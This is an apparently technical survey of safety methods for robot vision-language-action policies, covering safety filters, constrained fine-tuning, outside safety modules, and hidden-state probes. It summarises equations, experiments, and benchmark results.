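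Since the safety policy returns the safest action it can find, it may correct a small problem drastically. The filter also enforces only the constraint it was trained on, so someone who later wants the robot to avoid a vase has to label new images and solve the safety equation again.

### Showing the robot what to avoid

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the constraint without retraining by specifying it with an image. For example, a robot sweeping sweets across a table might have to keep them out of one area today and another tomorrow. The user supplies an image of the sweets in the forbidden area, and the margin measures how much the current scene differs from that image.

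The critic and safety policy take the encoded image as an extra input. During training, the algorithm repeatedly picks random images from the world model's data and treats each as the thing to avoid, so a single critic is trained on a wide range of constraints.

The similarity measure needs its own training, because a world model's raw latent states can be similar for reasons unrelated to safety. Agrawal and colleagues add a small network, trained on known positions, that keeps only the information relevant to the comparison. In simulation, the critic classified 48% of unsafe states as safe without this network and 8% with it.

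Agrawal and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the threshold for how similar is too similar, based on pairs of images that the user regards as showing the same failure. To recognise at least 90% of new pairs, given 99 examples, the method sorts the examples from most to least similar and sets the threshold at the 90th. The guarantee applies to recognising a failure in an image, not to predicting one. They apply the same threshold to the critic's predictions, assuming that its errors are small.

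Those errors mattered in the simulated car task. The threshold was meant to recognise 99.5% of failures, but the safety policy kept the car out of the forbidden circle from only 92.4% of the starting points where the exact solution could. A filter trained for one fixed circle did about as well, at 90.8%, so a single critic can apparently cover many constraints of the same kind without doing worse on each.

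On a physical arm, they replayed 30 recorded sweeps that brought objects close to a forbidden area. With the filter on, the objects were inside the area less than 2% of the time. They also compared the filter with three fixed ones, each trained for a different area. When the picture showed a place between two of these areas, only the new filter detected the danger. The filter can adapt only if the picture resembles something in the world model's training data, and the resemblance network needs detailed position labels.

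### Telling the robot what to avoid

A sentence is an easier way than a picture to tell a robot what to avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a reachability critic that takes instructions such as "avoid the wine bottle". The pretrained vision-and-language part of π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, processes the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own position. The critic and safety policy take the resulting features as input.

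Their filter also changes what happens after a rejection. Instead of the safest action, the robot takes the safe action *nearest* to the one the task policy proposed:

$$\min_a\ \lVert a - a^{\text{task}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s,a) > \epsilon$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the reachability critic's value for taking action $a$ now and acting as safely as possible afterwards, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin for error. Suppose the proposed action moves the gripper 5 centimetres into the fridge and the critic rejects it. The critic would accept moving 4 centimetres in and 1 to the left, or backing out 5 centimetres, which has a higher safety value. The rule picks the first because it is 1.4 centimetres from the proposed move and the second is 10, so the arm keeps moving towards the milk.

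The filter solves this approximately by sampling. It adds random noise to 100 copies of the proposed action and, in one of the three tasks, also draws 100 actions from the safety policy. If no candidate passes, the robot takes the safety policy's average action. Tabbara and colleagues found that this worked better overall than simply carrying out an action from the safety policy.

The filter was tested in simulation, with simple hand-written controllers that ignored the constraint. The robot had to carry a block to a target area in one task and wipe dirt off a table in another, each time avoiding the named objects. The results table compares the single language-conditioned filter with a separate filter for each object. Success counts runs that finished the task even if the robot hit something, and for wiping it is the share of dirt removed.

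| Filter | Carrying: success | Carrying: collisions | Wiping: success | Wiping: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 62% | 84% |
| Separate filters, camera images | 54% | 56% | 6% | 58% |
| One language filter, camera images | 40% | 46% | 6% | 72% |
| One language filter, exact positions | 60% | 46% | 9% | 48% |

With camera images, the language filter prevented about two in five collisions during carrying but only one in seven during wiping, and the robot left most of the dirt on the table. It often jittered in front of an obstacle without getting past it. Choosing the nearest safe action doesn't help when the controller keeps proposing the same blocked path and the robot must start with a large detour to get around the obstacle. Even with exact positions, the robot collided in nearly half of the runs, so poor vision explains only part of the problem.

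The filter responded to the instruction's wording. In the carrying task, the robot touched the object that the controller steered towards in 26% of runs when the instruction named that object, and in 74% when it didn't. For objects that had not appeared in the filter's training, the rates were closer, at 52% and 60%.

The sentence specifies which object this critic should avoid but not what counts as a failure, so training still relied on distances from the simulator to define failures. Tabbara and colleagues had hoped to use vision-language models, which answer questions about images, as general-purpose labellers. They tested eleven on images of robots disturbing objects they had been told to leave alone. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the failures, and four others recognised fewer than 2%. A margin learned from such labels would treat many real accidents as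 safe, and the safety equation would spread that error to the states leading up to them.

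## How are safety costs folded into the training of a pretrained robot policy?

A safety filter corrects individual actions without changing the task policy, so the policy can keep proposing the same blocked path. The alternative is to fine-tune the pretrained policy with a safety cost in its objective until it stops proposing such actions. SafeVLA (Zhang et al., NeurIPS 2025) takes this approach, and later methods use it as a baseline.

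The starting policy was *SPOC* (2023), which learned household tasks by imitating shortest paths in simulation. It is small for a vision-language-action model, with roughly 20 million weights as calculated from its layer sizes, not counting the pretrained image and text encoders. It chooses one action at a time from a list of 20, such as driving 20 centimetres forward or moving the arm by 2 centimetres, so action chunks don't complicate the training.

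### The objective and one training cycle

SafeVLA treats the task as a constrained Markov decision process with a cost limit $b$. Training turns this into a single expression:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - b\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $J_R$ its expected reward and $J_C$ its expected cost. The reward depends only on whether the robot completes the task. If the cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough multiplier $\lambda$ makes the policy's total score arbitrarily low. If the cost is under the limit, the score is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, so only the reward counts.

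In practice the algorithm adjusts the policy and the multiplier in turn, a little at a time. One cycle has four steps:

1. *Rollouts.* The current policy acts in 32 copies of the simulator for 128 steps each, which gives 4,096 steps of experience with rewards and violations.
2. *Advantages.* An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than a critic's estimate for that state. The algorithm computes one advantage for reward, $A_r$, and one for cost, $A_c$. A positive $A_c$ means more violations than the critic predicted.
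3. *Policy update.* PPO makes an action more likely if the combined advantage below is positive and less likely if it is negative.
4. *Multiplier update.* The multiplier changes by $\alpha\,(J_C - b)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}$$

Step 2 needs an estimate of future cost, so this method also trains a safety critic. Zhang and colleagues assign the cost of a multi-step violation to its last step, so the critic has to be trained to trace the violation back to its cause, as is usual for safety critics. The developers use the critic only to update the policy during training. They then discard it, and the robot runs the policy alone.

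### How the multiplier changes the policy

On the navigation task, fine-tuning for reward alone settled at a cost of 11.6 per episode, and Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of that, or 2.3. The multiplier starts at 0.001 and the step size is 0.035.

Suppose the robot can squeeze past a table to save time. The shortcut has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 1. The average costs in this table are made up, and they fall much faster than in real training:

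| Cycle | Average cost | Cost minus limit | Multiplier afterwards | Combined advantage of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.001 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 12 | 9.7 | 0.34 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.7 | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.59 | −0.05 |

At first, training reinforces the shortcut almost as if collisions carried no penalty. After the second cycle, it discourages the shortcut, and the multiplier starts to fall once the safety cost is below the limit.

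The same multiplier applies in every state, however safe. In a wide living room, a slightly quicker route might have a reward advantage of 0.1 and a cost advantage of 0.2, because it passes a little closer to a lamp. At a multiplier of 0.6, training discourages this route as well, although the collisions that raised the multiplier happened in cramped hallways. In an empty room where no action affects the cost, the division by $1+\lambda$ still shrinks the task's learning signal to 63% of its size. A run-time filter with a fixed threshold would leave the robot alone in both rooms. (ShieldVLA's gate is an attempt to avoid this side effect, and its developers compared it with SafeVLA directly.)

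The multiplier is also slow to react. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) object that the simulator usually reports a cost only after a collision has begun, and that the multiplier grows only after the robot has exceeded its budget. They consider this too late for a vehicle at racing speed, so they add a frozen vision-language model during training to anticipate danger. The delay matters less for SafeVLA because its robot's early collisions happen in simulation.

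### Houses full of hazards

Zhang and colleagues built Safety-CHORES, which adds hazards to *SPOC*'s household benchmark. A simulated wheeled robot with an arm and two cameras must find an object, pick one up, or do both. It has up to 600 steps and is tested in houses it has not trained in.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' videos, a robot without safety training pushes a cooler across the floor, scatters billiard balls and repeatedly hits a drawer with its arm before picking up the bowl it was sent for.

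The main baseline was *FLaRe* (2024), which fine-tunes the same starting policy for task success only and has also worked on a real Stretch RE-1 robot. The other baselines included *SPOC* without further training, versions of *SPOC* given the target's true position in the image, a navigation policy trained from scratch, and a variant of *FLaRe* with a fixed penalty for violations.

Compared with *FLaRe*, SafeVLA cut the total safety cost over the three tasks by 83.58%. Average task success rose from 78% to 81%, a relative gain of 3.85%. With 543 test tasks, a difference that small could be chance, so the more secure finding is that the robot became much safer without getting worse at its tasks.

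A breakdown by hazard shows where the cost went:

| Hazard | What counts as a violation | *SPOC* | *FLaRe* | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Repeated collisions in a confined space | 7.45 | 7.79 | 0.54 |
| Blind spot | Hitting something seen earlier but now out of view | 5.05 | 3.73 | 1.09 |
| Critical point | Making a precariously placed object fall | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Fragile collection | Knocking over items that stand close together | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
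| Dangerous equipment | Touching something like a gas canister or saw | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Corners and blind spots made up 96% of *FLaRe*'s cost, so the reduction in total cost mostly reflects fewer bumps into walls and furniture. The robot touched dangerous equipment less often than with *SPOC* but about three times as often as with *FLaRe*. Training gives every violation the same weight, so bumping a gas canister is penalized no more than bumping a door frame. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments would need costs weighted by severity.

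SafeVLA also reports that none of its runs had a safety cost above 10, and that its worst run had 1/35 the cost of *FLaRe*'s worst. The first claim can hardly hold for the task of finding and fetching an object, where SafeVLA's average cost was 8.98.

The SafeVLA paper also concludes that its policy's safety no longer depends on whether the task succeeds. The correlation between cost and success was −0.39 for FLaRe and −0.18 for SafeVLA. The paper treats the second as no correlation because its p-value of 0.014 misses the paper's 1% cut-off, but it would pass the more common 5% one, so the correlation is weaker but probably still present.

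The hazards in the training houses improved both safety and success. When Zhang and colleagues used the same algorithm in simple one-room scenes without hazards, the navigation cost rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. The adjustable multiplier also helped, giving a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same cost limit.

### Unfamiliar scenes

Zhang and colleagues then changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test houses, separately and all together. Navigation success fell by 4.2 percentage points on average, and the average cost rose from 1.85 to 2.94. That is still far below *FLaRe*'s cost of about 12 in normal houses, but the cost exceeded the training limit of 2.3 in all four cases. On the fetching task, new colours alone raised the cost from 8.98 to 15.3.

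Changing the instructions had less effect on SafeVLA's cost. With synonyms in the instruction, its navigation cost rose from 1.9 to 2.5, while FLaRe's rose from 12.4 to 41.5. Garbled text cut SafeVLA's success rate to 30%, but its cost stayed at 2.5. In a separate collection of 81 kinds of places, including shops and hospitals, SafeVLA had an average cost of 1.0 and a success rate of 39%, compared with 10.5 and 37% for FLaRe.

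Zhang and colleagues also tested SafeVLA on five new kinds of violation proposed by GPT-4, such as colliding with walls or getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA's total cost for these was 0.53, against 11.14 for *FLaRe*. This result is less informative than it looks, because the new violations were largely the same accidents as before: the original five categories already covered at least 95% of each new one.

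They ran a pick-up task on a physical robot with two arms and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success or collision rates. Separate software first converted the camera images into object positions, so the test doesn't show how well a policy that works directly from images would transfer.

### Practising inside a video model

SafeVLA needs a simulator that can detect each violation. *SafeDojo* replaces most of the simulator training with training in a world model, a 14-billion-parameter video generator that predicts eight frames for each chunk of eight actions. Earlier work such as *FOSP* (2024), which improved image-based robot policies, had already used world models for safety fine-tuning. SafeDojo applies the idea to a VLA with 7 billion parameters.

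From each starting scene, the policy makes 16 imagined attempts. A classifier estimates task success from the predicted frames, and a small network, the *safety head*, estimates the chance of contact at each step. An attempt's cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so that a long safe stretch doesn't average out a brief danger. The algorithm computes separate reward and cost advantages by comparing each attempt with its group's average, so it needs no critic to estimate long-run value. It then multiplies the cost advantage by a Lagrange multiplier and subtracts the result from the reward advantage.

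For each group of four tasks, the world model and safety head learned from 1,500 simulated runs, half of which included collisions. The policy then practiced in runs generated by the world model. This added no more collisions. One SafeVLA policy, trained for comparison, went through 4,282 unsafe runs, nearly six times the number of collision runs above.

The tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles. On Level I the obstacles stand near the target object. On Level II, which none of the policies trained on, they stand further away but in the arm's path. A safe success is a completed task without a collision. All the policies in this table started from the same VLA:

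| Training | Task success, Level I | No collision, Level I | Safe success, Level I | Safe success, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free runs only | 52.1% | 63.9% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Reward only, in the simulator | 54.1% | 61.4% | 39.9% | 43.3% |
| Reward only, in a world model (WMPO) | 60.6% | 64.4% | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 72.8% | 53.3% | 49.6% |

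SafeDojo beat SafeVLA on Level I almost entirely because it finished more tasks; the two collided about equally often. On Level II, they tied.

Tests on physical Franka arms followed the same pattern. With a box in the arm's path and ten trials on each of five tasks, SafeDojo completed 38 of 50 trials and SafeVLA completed 20. Nearly all of these successful trials avoided touching the box (35 for SafeDojo and 18 for SafeVLA). SafeDojo had trained on 50 collision-free demonstrations of each real task and no real collisions.

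SafeDojo constrains *predicted* cost. At the chosen checkpoint, this cost averaged 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2, yet the robots collided in 27% of Level I episodes. *SafeDojo* notes that meeting the predicted limit does not show that the original constraint holds in deployment.

The adjustable multiplier also did not remove the need to choose a good weight. On one task, safe success was 58% when the multiplier started at 0.2, but 38% at 0.1 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and the multiplier can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so going from 0.6 to 0.2 would take at least 40 updates.

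### One policy, and what it takes to get it

Folding the safety cost into the training objective produces the simplest system to run after training. The robot runs one policy of the same size as before, with no critic or world model to evaluate before it moves and no second controller whose commands could conflict with the policy's. Because the cost influences the whole route, a fine-tuned policy can also learn to plan a detour from the start, whereas some of the filtered robots got stuck in front of obstacles.

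Training a policy with safety costs requires access to its weights, which rules out models offered only as a service. It also requires many training steps. SafeVLA trained for 15 million steps on the simpler tasks and 25 million on the hardest, using eight H100 processors. At one step per second, a single physical robot would need about 174 days for 15 million steps, not counting repairs. SafeDojo reduces collisions but not computing. It used 32 processors just to train the policy, and it trained a separate policy for each task.

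Changing the constraint on a policy trained with safety costs means training it again. If the owner of a household robot decides that it must stay out of the nursery, SafeVLA needs a new cost signal and more rollouts, while a filter like AnySafe can accept an image of the forbidden situation as input.

The limit also applies only to the average cost across the situations in training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could instead limit the average cost of the worst episodes, which would target rare disasters more directly. Even then, nothing would check the policy's actions at run time. When new wall colours pushed the robot's cost over its limit, the multiplier stayed the same because it is only adjusted during training.

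## Can an outside safety module protect a pretrained policy that is never retrained?

The alternative to fine-tuning is to freeze the policy and put a safety module between it and the motors.

One reason to use an outside module is that retraining the policy can be impractical. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that retraining a VLA takes too much computing power and too much safe real-world data, which people have to collect by hand. *ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a policy fine-tuned on recoveries may forget skills it already had. An outside module can also guard a closed model, using only the camera images, the robot's own sensor readings and the proposed actions.

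Many VLAs also sample their actions at random, so if the first proposal looks dangerous, a second one may not be.

Unlike the task policy in Recovery RL, a frozen policy doesn't learn from being stopped, so it may keep proposing the same blocked movement. An outside module therefore has to get the robot into a situation where the policy proposes a different action.

### A second between decisions

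A policy that outputs commands in chunks is harder for the module to protect. A chunk of 16 commands can last about a second, during which an arm might move 30 centimetres. If the module checks only the start of the chunk, it can miss a collision at the end. If it interrupts the chunk halfway, the robot has to wait for the policy to compute a new one.

The module may be slow too, because a predictor that can interpret camera images is often a large model itself. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its predictor on a frozen vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. On a real robot, the predictor runs in parallel with the policy so that the arm doesn't have to wait. SafeLoop decides whether to intervene once every 20 control steps, or about once a second, so it can miss a hazard that develops between two decisions.

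### Save a position, then go back to it

SafeLoop predicts two kinds of hazard. *Body hazards* are collisions, uncontrolled movements and the arm getting stuck. *Object hazards* are drops, toppled objects and disturbances to things the robot should leave alone. Missed grasps don't count as either kind.

From the last three camera frames, the robot's joint readings, the instruction and the proposed action, the predictor outputs four numbers: a probability and a time to hazard for each kind. If the next hazard comes at step $t_*$ and the predictor looks $\tau$ steps ahead, the training targets at step $t$ are

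$$p = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_* \le t + \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \Delta = \frac{\min(t_* - t,\ \tau)}{\tau}$$

With a window of 40 steps, a collision 10 steps ahead gives $p = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.25$, while one 60 steps ahead gives $p = 0$ and $\Delta = 1$. The labels come directly from recorded runs of the frozen policy, so this predictor needs no Bellman equation. Automatic rules detect the hazards in simulation, and people label the video clips for real robots.

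A second, much smaller network, the *decider*, reads recent forecasts and joint positions and picks one of three responses:

- *Continue* with the policy's actions.
- *Record* the present joint positions and their predicted risk as a waypoint.
- *Roll back* to the stored waypoint with the lowest risk, along a path that a motion planner has checked for collisions. The policy then gets a fresh observation and proposes new actions.

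Lou and colleagues first trained the decider to imitate a simple rule with fixed risk thresholds, then improved it with PPO in simulation. They rewarded finishing the task and penalised hazards and needless interventions. A waiting period and a cap on rollbacks help prevent endless loops.

At the fridge, the arm might save a waypoint just outside the door. If it goes in at a bad angle and the predicted risk rises, it backs out to that waypoint. The VLA then samples another approach, which may leave the forearm more room.

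Lou and colleagues tested SafeLoop on 24 simulated LIBERO tasks with 16 random seeds each, for a total of 384 runs per method. Adding SafeLoop to OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, reduced the share of runs with a body hazard from 22.9% to 5.7%, while task success went from 67.7% to 68.2%. With the stronger π0.5, the share of runs with a body hazard fell from 8.3% to 3.6%.

Task success hardly changed even where hazards fell most. With π0, the predecessor of π0.5, object hazards fell from 30.2% to 6.8% of runs, but success rose only from 59.4% to 59.6%. So most of the runs that SafeLoop made safer would have succeeded anyway or still failed for some other reason. Lou and colleagues point out that a wrapper doesn't make the frozen policy better at its task.

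The experiments also included three tasks on physical arms, each run 25 times: folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer. The predictor was fine-tuned on labelled real images, but the decider was unchanged from simulation. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and the success rate was close to that of the policy alone.

### Is going back better than asking again?

The cheaper response to an alarm is to stay put and sample another action. Lou and colleagues compared this with rollback, using π0:

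| Version | Task success | Runs with body hazard | Runs with object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New action from the same position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Rollback, fixed risk thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| SafeLoop without camera images | 42.7% | 14.6% | 21.9% |

Resampling removed more than half of the object hazards but only a fifth of the body hazards. SafeLoop removed at least three quarters of each. Rollback therefore helps most when the hazard involves the arm itself, as with the forearm wedged behind the jar.

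The trained decider adds little protection. Replacing it with fixed thresholds led to body hazards in about 8 more runs out of 384. A good predictor matters far more. Without images, SafeLoop still reduced hazards, but its success rate was 17 points lower than that of π0 with no safety module.

Lou and colleagues also tried halting the robot at each alarm, and success fell to nearly zero. The predictor must therefore raise an alarm at some point in almost every run, including the many that would have succeeded. Rollback makes this tolerable because a false alarm causes only a short detour.

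Halting worked much better with a different detector, SAFE, which predicts failure from the VLA's internal features. When SAFE's alarms stopped the robot, 4.7% of runs had body hazards, 10.7% had object hazards and 56.3% succeeded. When the robot backtracked instead, the figures were 4.4%, 9.9% and 58.0%. Compared with backtracking on SAFE's alarms, SafeLoop had about 3 more runs with a body hazard, 12 fewer with an object hazard and 6 more successes. Lou and colleagues attribute the difference in object hazards to the timing of SAFE's score, which often rises only after the object has fallen.

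These margins are small, which weakens the claim that a robot must recover rather than stop. The performance lost by stopping seems to depend mostly on the detector's false alarm rate.

### What rollback can't restore

Rollback returns the arm to its earlier position, but it does not repair a broken jar or bring back a cup that has rolled away. Lou and colleagues count such changes as hazards or failures. A "safe" waypoint is also only a position with low predicted risk, with no proof that the robot can safely continue from it.

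The simulation normally moved the joints back to the waypoint, but as a fallback it restored the saved state directly, which no physical robot can do. This fallback may have inflated the simulated results, but it was not available in the real-robot tests.

Rollback also depends on the policy acting differently when it tries again. If the policy always makes the same mistake from the same view, the arm will go back and repeat it until it reaches the cap on rollbacks.

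### When the policy always gives the same answer

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) deals with policies that give one fixed action for each observation. Querying the policy again with the same observation would return the same action, so the safety module changes the action itself.

TAIL-Safe learns a score $Q(s,a)$ for the frozen policy $\pi$:

$$Q(s,a) = \min\left\{h(s,a),\ \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)\right\}$$

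Like a reachability critic's value, the score is the smallest margin along the trajectory, but it assumes that the robot follows the frozen policy instead of taking the safest actions. The margin $h$ combines measurements of whether the target object is in view, whether the image resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network changes the weights of these measurements during the task because the gripper always hides the object when grasping it. A negative score predicts task failure rather than harm.

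When the score is negative, TAIL-Safe moves the action a short distance in the direction that raises the score fastest:

$$a \leftarrow a + 0.05\,\frac{\nabla_a Q(s,a)}{\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) \rVert}$$

It repeats this up to ten times, stopping once the score is no longer negative. This works only if the score has a usable slope. Ahmed and Begum therefore add a training term that makes the score peak at actions from successful runs and fall off smoothly around them. With this term, the average slope was 0.80, which is enough to raise a score of −0.1 above zero in three steps. With neither this term nor a limit on how sharply the score may change, the average slope was 0.036, and the same correction would take 56 steps.

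A critic can therefore be good at detecting danger and useless for escaping it. In one comparison, a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier ranked states almost as well as TAIL-Safe's score but was nearly flat across 97% of the unsafe region. Climbing its slope produced a good action only 6.9% of the time, against 100% for TAIL-Safe. (A version of TAIL-Safe's own score was the judge, so this test favours it.)

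The failures in the training data came from a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the scene that takes about 20 minutes to build from 100 photographs. The policy ran about 500 times per task in this simulation, with objects shifted by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees. About 40% of the runs failed, without risk to the real arm.

On the physical Franka arm, the policy alone picked up a sweet in 25% of runs and placed one in a bowl in 20%. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in all 50 runs of each task, averaging less than one recovery per run. Fifty straight successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. The result applies only to disturbances like those in the twin, because Ahmed and Begum say the score becomes unreliable beyond them. They also say that some grasps worked better in the twin than on the real arm.

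Their policy was small and was trained on 45 demonstrations per task. For policies that sample their actions, they suggest adapting the method to correct the average action, but this remains untested.

### Imagining a chunk before the robot starts it

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks each chunk as a whole. Its policy is a *world-action model*, which predicts future video as well as actions. Before the robot moves, the model predicts how the scene will look after the proposed 16 commands. A small network called Safe-Guard then scores risk from the current and predicted images, the robot's state and every command. The riskiest command alone can make the whole chunk count as unsafe.

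If the score is too high, the arm retreats a limited distance towards the start of the last accepted chunk and the policy proposes a new chunk. The robot stops after three rejections in a row. The policy takes 92 milliseconds per decision and the check adds 32, so the check can run before every chunk.

Safe-Guard learned from about 25,000 labelled examples. Shan and colleagues altered expert movements, for instance by lowering the gripper's target into the table or loosening its grip during transport, and recorded what happened. In 400 simulated trials on four tasks, the share of hazardous trials fell from 27.0% to 10.8%, and the success rate rose from 78.5% to 81.3%. On four tasks that were not in its training data, the hazardous share fell from 29.8% to 17.3%.

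Shan and colleagues tested whether simply retreating more often would prevent accidents by rejecting chunks at random, at the same rate as Safe-Guard. In this smaller test of 80 trials, random rejection lowered the share of hazardous trials only from 27.5% to 25.0%, while Safe-Guard lowered it to 10.0%, so the choice of which chunks to reject accounted for most of the improvement. The imagined images also helped. Without them, 16.8% of the 400 trials were hazardous, and most of the extra accidents were drops and falls, which are hard to predict from the commands alone.

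Most rejections were still false alarms. In a near-identical run with another trained version of Safe-Guard, the policy proposed 9,936 chunks, of which 178 were hazardous:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous chunks | 146 | 32 |
| Safe chunks | 520 | 9,238 |

Safe-Guard caught 82% of the hazardous chunks and rejected only 5.3% of the safe ones. But safe chunks outnumbered hazardous ones 55 to 1, so nearly four in five rejections were mistakes. A mistaken retreat took about 1.4 seconds in a related test, which is a small delay for tabletop tasks. The policy often proposed a similar chunk after a retreat, so the 178 hazardous chunks came from only 105 trials.

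Shan and colleagues tested Safe-Guard on a physical UR7e arm in 60 staged situations, such as a bottle standing in the arm's path. Safe-Guard reduced hazards from 43 to 6 and raised completed tasks from 18 to 44. It had first been trained on 258 real examples that people had checked. Training on only those examples left 23 hazards, and training on only simulated data left 25.

General-purpose models did not do this job well without training for it. On 300 questions about whether a chunk was hazardous, Safe-Guard had a balanced accuracy of 94.2%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-6-Astra and 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The two general-purpose models were not given the imagined images.

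WAtcher depends more on its policy than SafeLoop does. The policy stays frozen, but Safe-Guard needs the policy's video part, which an ordinary VLA doesn't have and a closed model wouldn't expose. Shan and colleagues warn that if the video part cannot predict a hazard, the policy may propose an action that leads to it, and Safe-Guard may accept that action. On real images, the video part's predictions blurred after about 0.3 seconds.

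### A second controller for a policy that can't adapt

Recovery RL's handover to another controller is harder to use with a frozen policy. In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Chen and Nan (2026) tested this handover on a simulated arm that had to carry an object over a wall. At the risk threshold used in training, the arm collided in 6% of runs but never finished the task. With a looser threshold, it finished the task in 92% of runs but collided in 97%. They attribute the failure to recovery actions replacing the actions needed to make progress on the task. Freezing the policy probably made this worse, because the policy couldn't learn to stop steering at the wall.

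The safety module intervenes in stages. Its critic has two outputs, one for collision risk and one for getting close to an obstacle or moving towards it. At moderate risk, the module searches for a safer action near the proposed one. A recovery policy adds a larger correction only when the arm is very close to the obstacle and the collision risk is high. With the module, collisions fell from 94.0% to 13.3% of 150 runs, and success rose from 90.0% to 95.3%. The recovery policy alone achieved the same success rate, but 28.0% of runs had collisions, so the small early corrections helped prevent them.

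All of these tests were in simulation with small policies, and the critic received exact distances to obstacles. Chen and Nan also describe a problem for any critic that keeps learning during deployment. When an intervention works, the new data shows a dangerous situation with no collision after it. The critic may then learn to rate that situation as safe, and its warnings may weaken.

ReCoVLA uses a second controller to repair failures after they happen. A vision-language model examines five images taken 15 seconds apart and classifies what went wrong, such as a dropped can or a toolbox left open. A *residual policy* for that kind of failure then adds a correction to each of the frozen VLA's actions. Hu, Huang and colleagues trained these policies in simulation, with rewards that follow the order of the repair. For example, a policy gets no reward for moving an object to its destination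 until the gripper holds it.

On three simulated tasks with 20 trials each, success rose from 36.7% to 66.7%, and on a physical Fetch robot it reached 61.7%. Residual policies cover only failures that someone has reproduced in simulation, so the VLA runs uncorrected when any other failure occurs. The images also show a dropped can only once it is on the floor. The robot can pick the can up again, but it couldn't recover a glass that broke in the fall.

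### Geometry in place of a learned critic

The safety layer in *VLSA*, called AEGIS, has no learned critic and needs no examples of accidents. A vision-language model names the obstacle most likely to get in the way, and an object detector and depth cameras locate it. AEGIS then encloses the obstacle and the gripper in two ellipsoids and computes the distance $h$ between them. It picks the action closest to the VLA's proposal that satisfies a *control barrier* condition:

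$$\dot{h} \ge -10\,h$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the distance changes, so the rule limits how fast the gripper may approach. The limit is 50 centimetres per second at a distance of 5 centimetres, 10 centimetres per second at 1 centimetre, and zero at contact. Solving for the action takes about a third of a millisecond.

Hu, Liu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. On SafeLIBERO, the safety layer raised π0.5's share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% and its task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. In some of the remaining 31% of episodes, the vision system identified the wrong obstacle or underestimated its size. In others, another part of the arm hit something, because the safety condition covers only the gripper.

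Shan and colleagues compared a geometric check with their learned one directly. They gave the geometric check the exact shapes and positions of everything in the simulator and set both to reject chunks at the same rate. The table shows how many of 400 trials had a hazard, sorted by what happened first:

| Check | Contact | Drop or fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 56 | 108 |
| Geometric | 11 | 49 | 60 |
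| Safe-Guard | 14 | 25 | 39 |
| Both | 9 | 27 | 36 |

The geometric method was slightly better at preventing contacts, but a real robot would first have to estimate the objects' shapes from its cameras. The method did little to prevent drops, because the distance between two objects doesn't indicate whether a grip will hold.

A geometric layer also can't prevent the frozen policy from failing after a correction. Hu, Liu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm over an obstacle to heights that were rare in the VLA's training data. The arm was safe there, but the policy behaved erratically and did not return to its task. On the longest tasks, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 16.5% to 59.8% but lowered the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%.

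## Do a robot model's internal features reveal that it is about to fail?

Most of the safety modules described so far are separate from the policy, so they need their own way to interpret the camera images, such as SafeLoop's second vision-language model. But the policy already processes the same images to choose its action. If the features it computes differ between successful and failed runs, a very small network could detect the difference with almost no extra computation.

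### Reading a hidden state

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The lists between the input and the output are called *hidden states*, or internal features. In a VLA, they carry information about the scene, the instruction and the coming movement. This information is spread over thousands of numbers, so nobody can tell whether the grip is slipping by looking up a single number.

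A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot e + b)$$

Here $e$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the total into that range. Researchers record hidden states from successful and failed runs, then adjust $w$ and $b$ until the failed runs score higher, without changing the policy.

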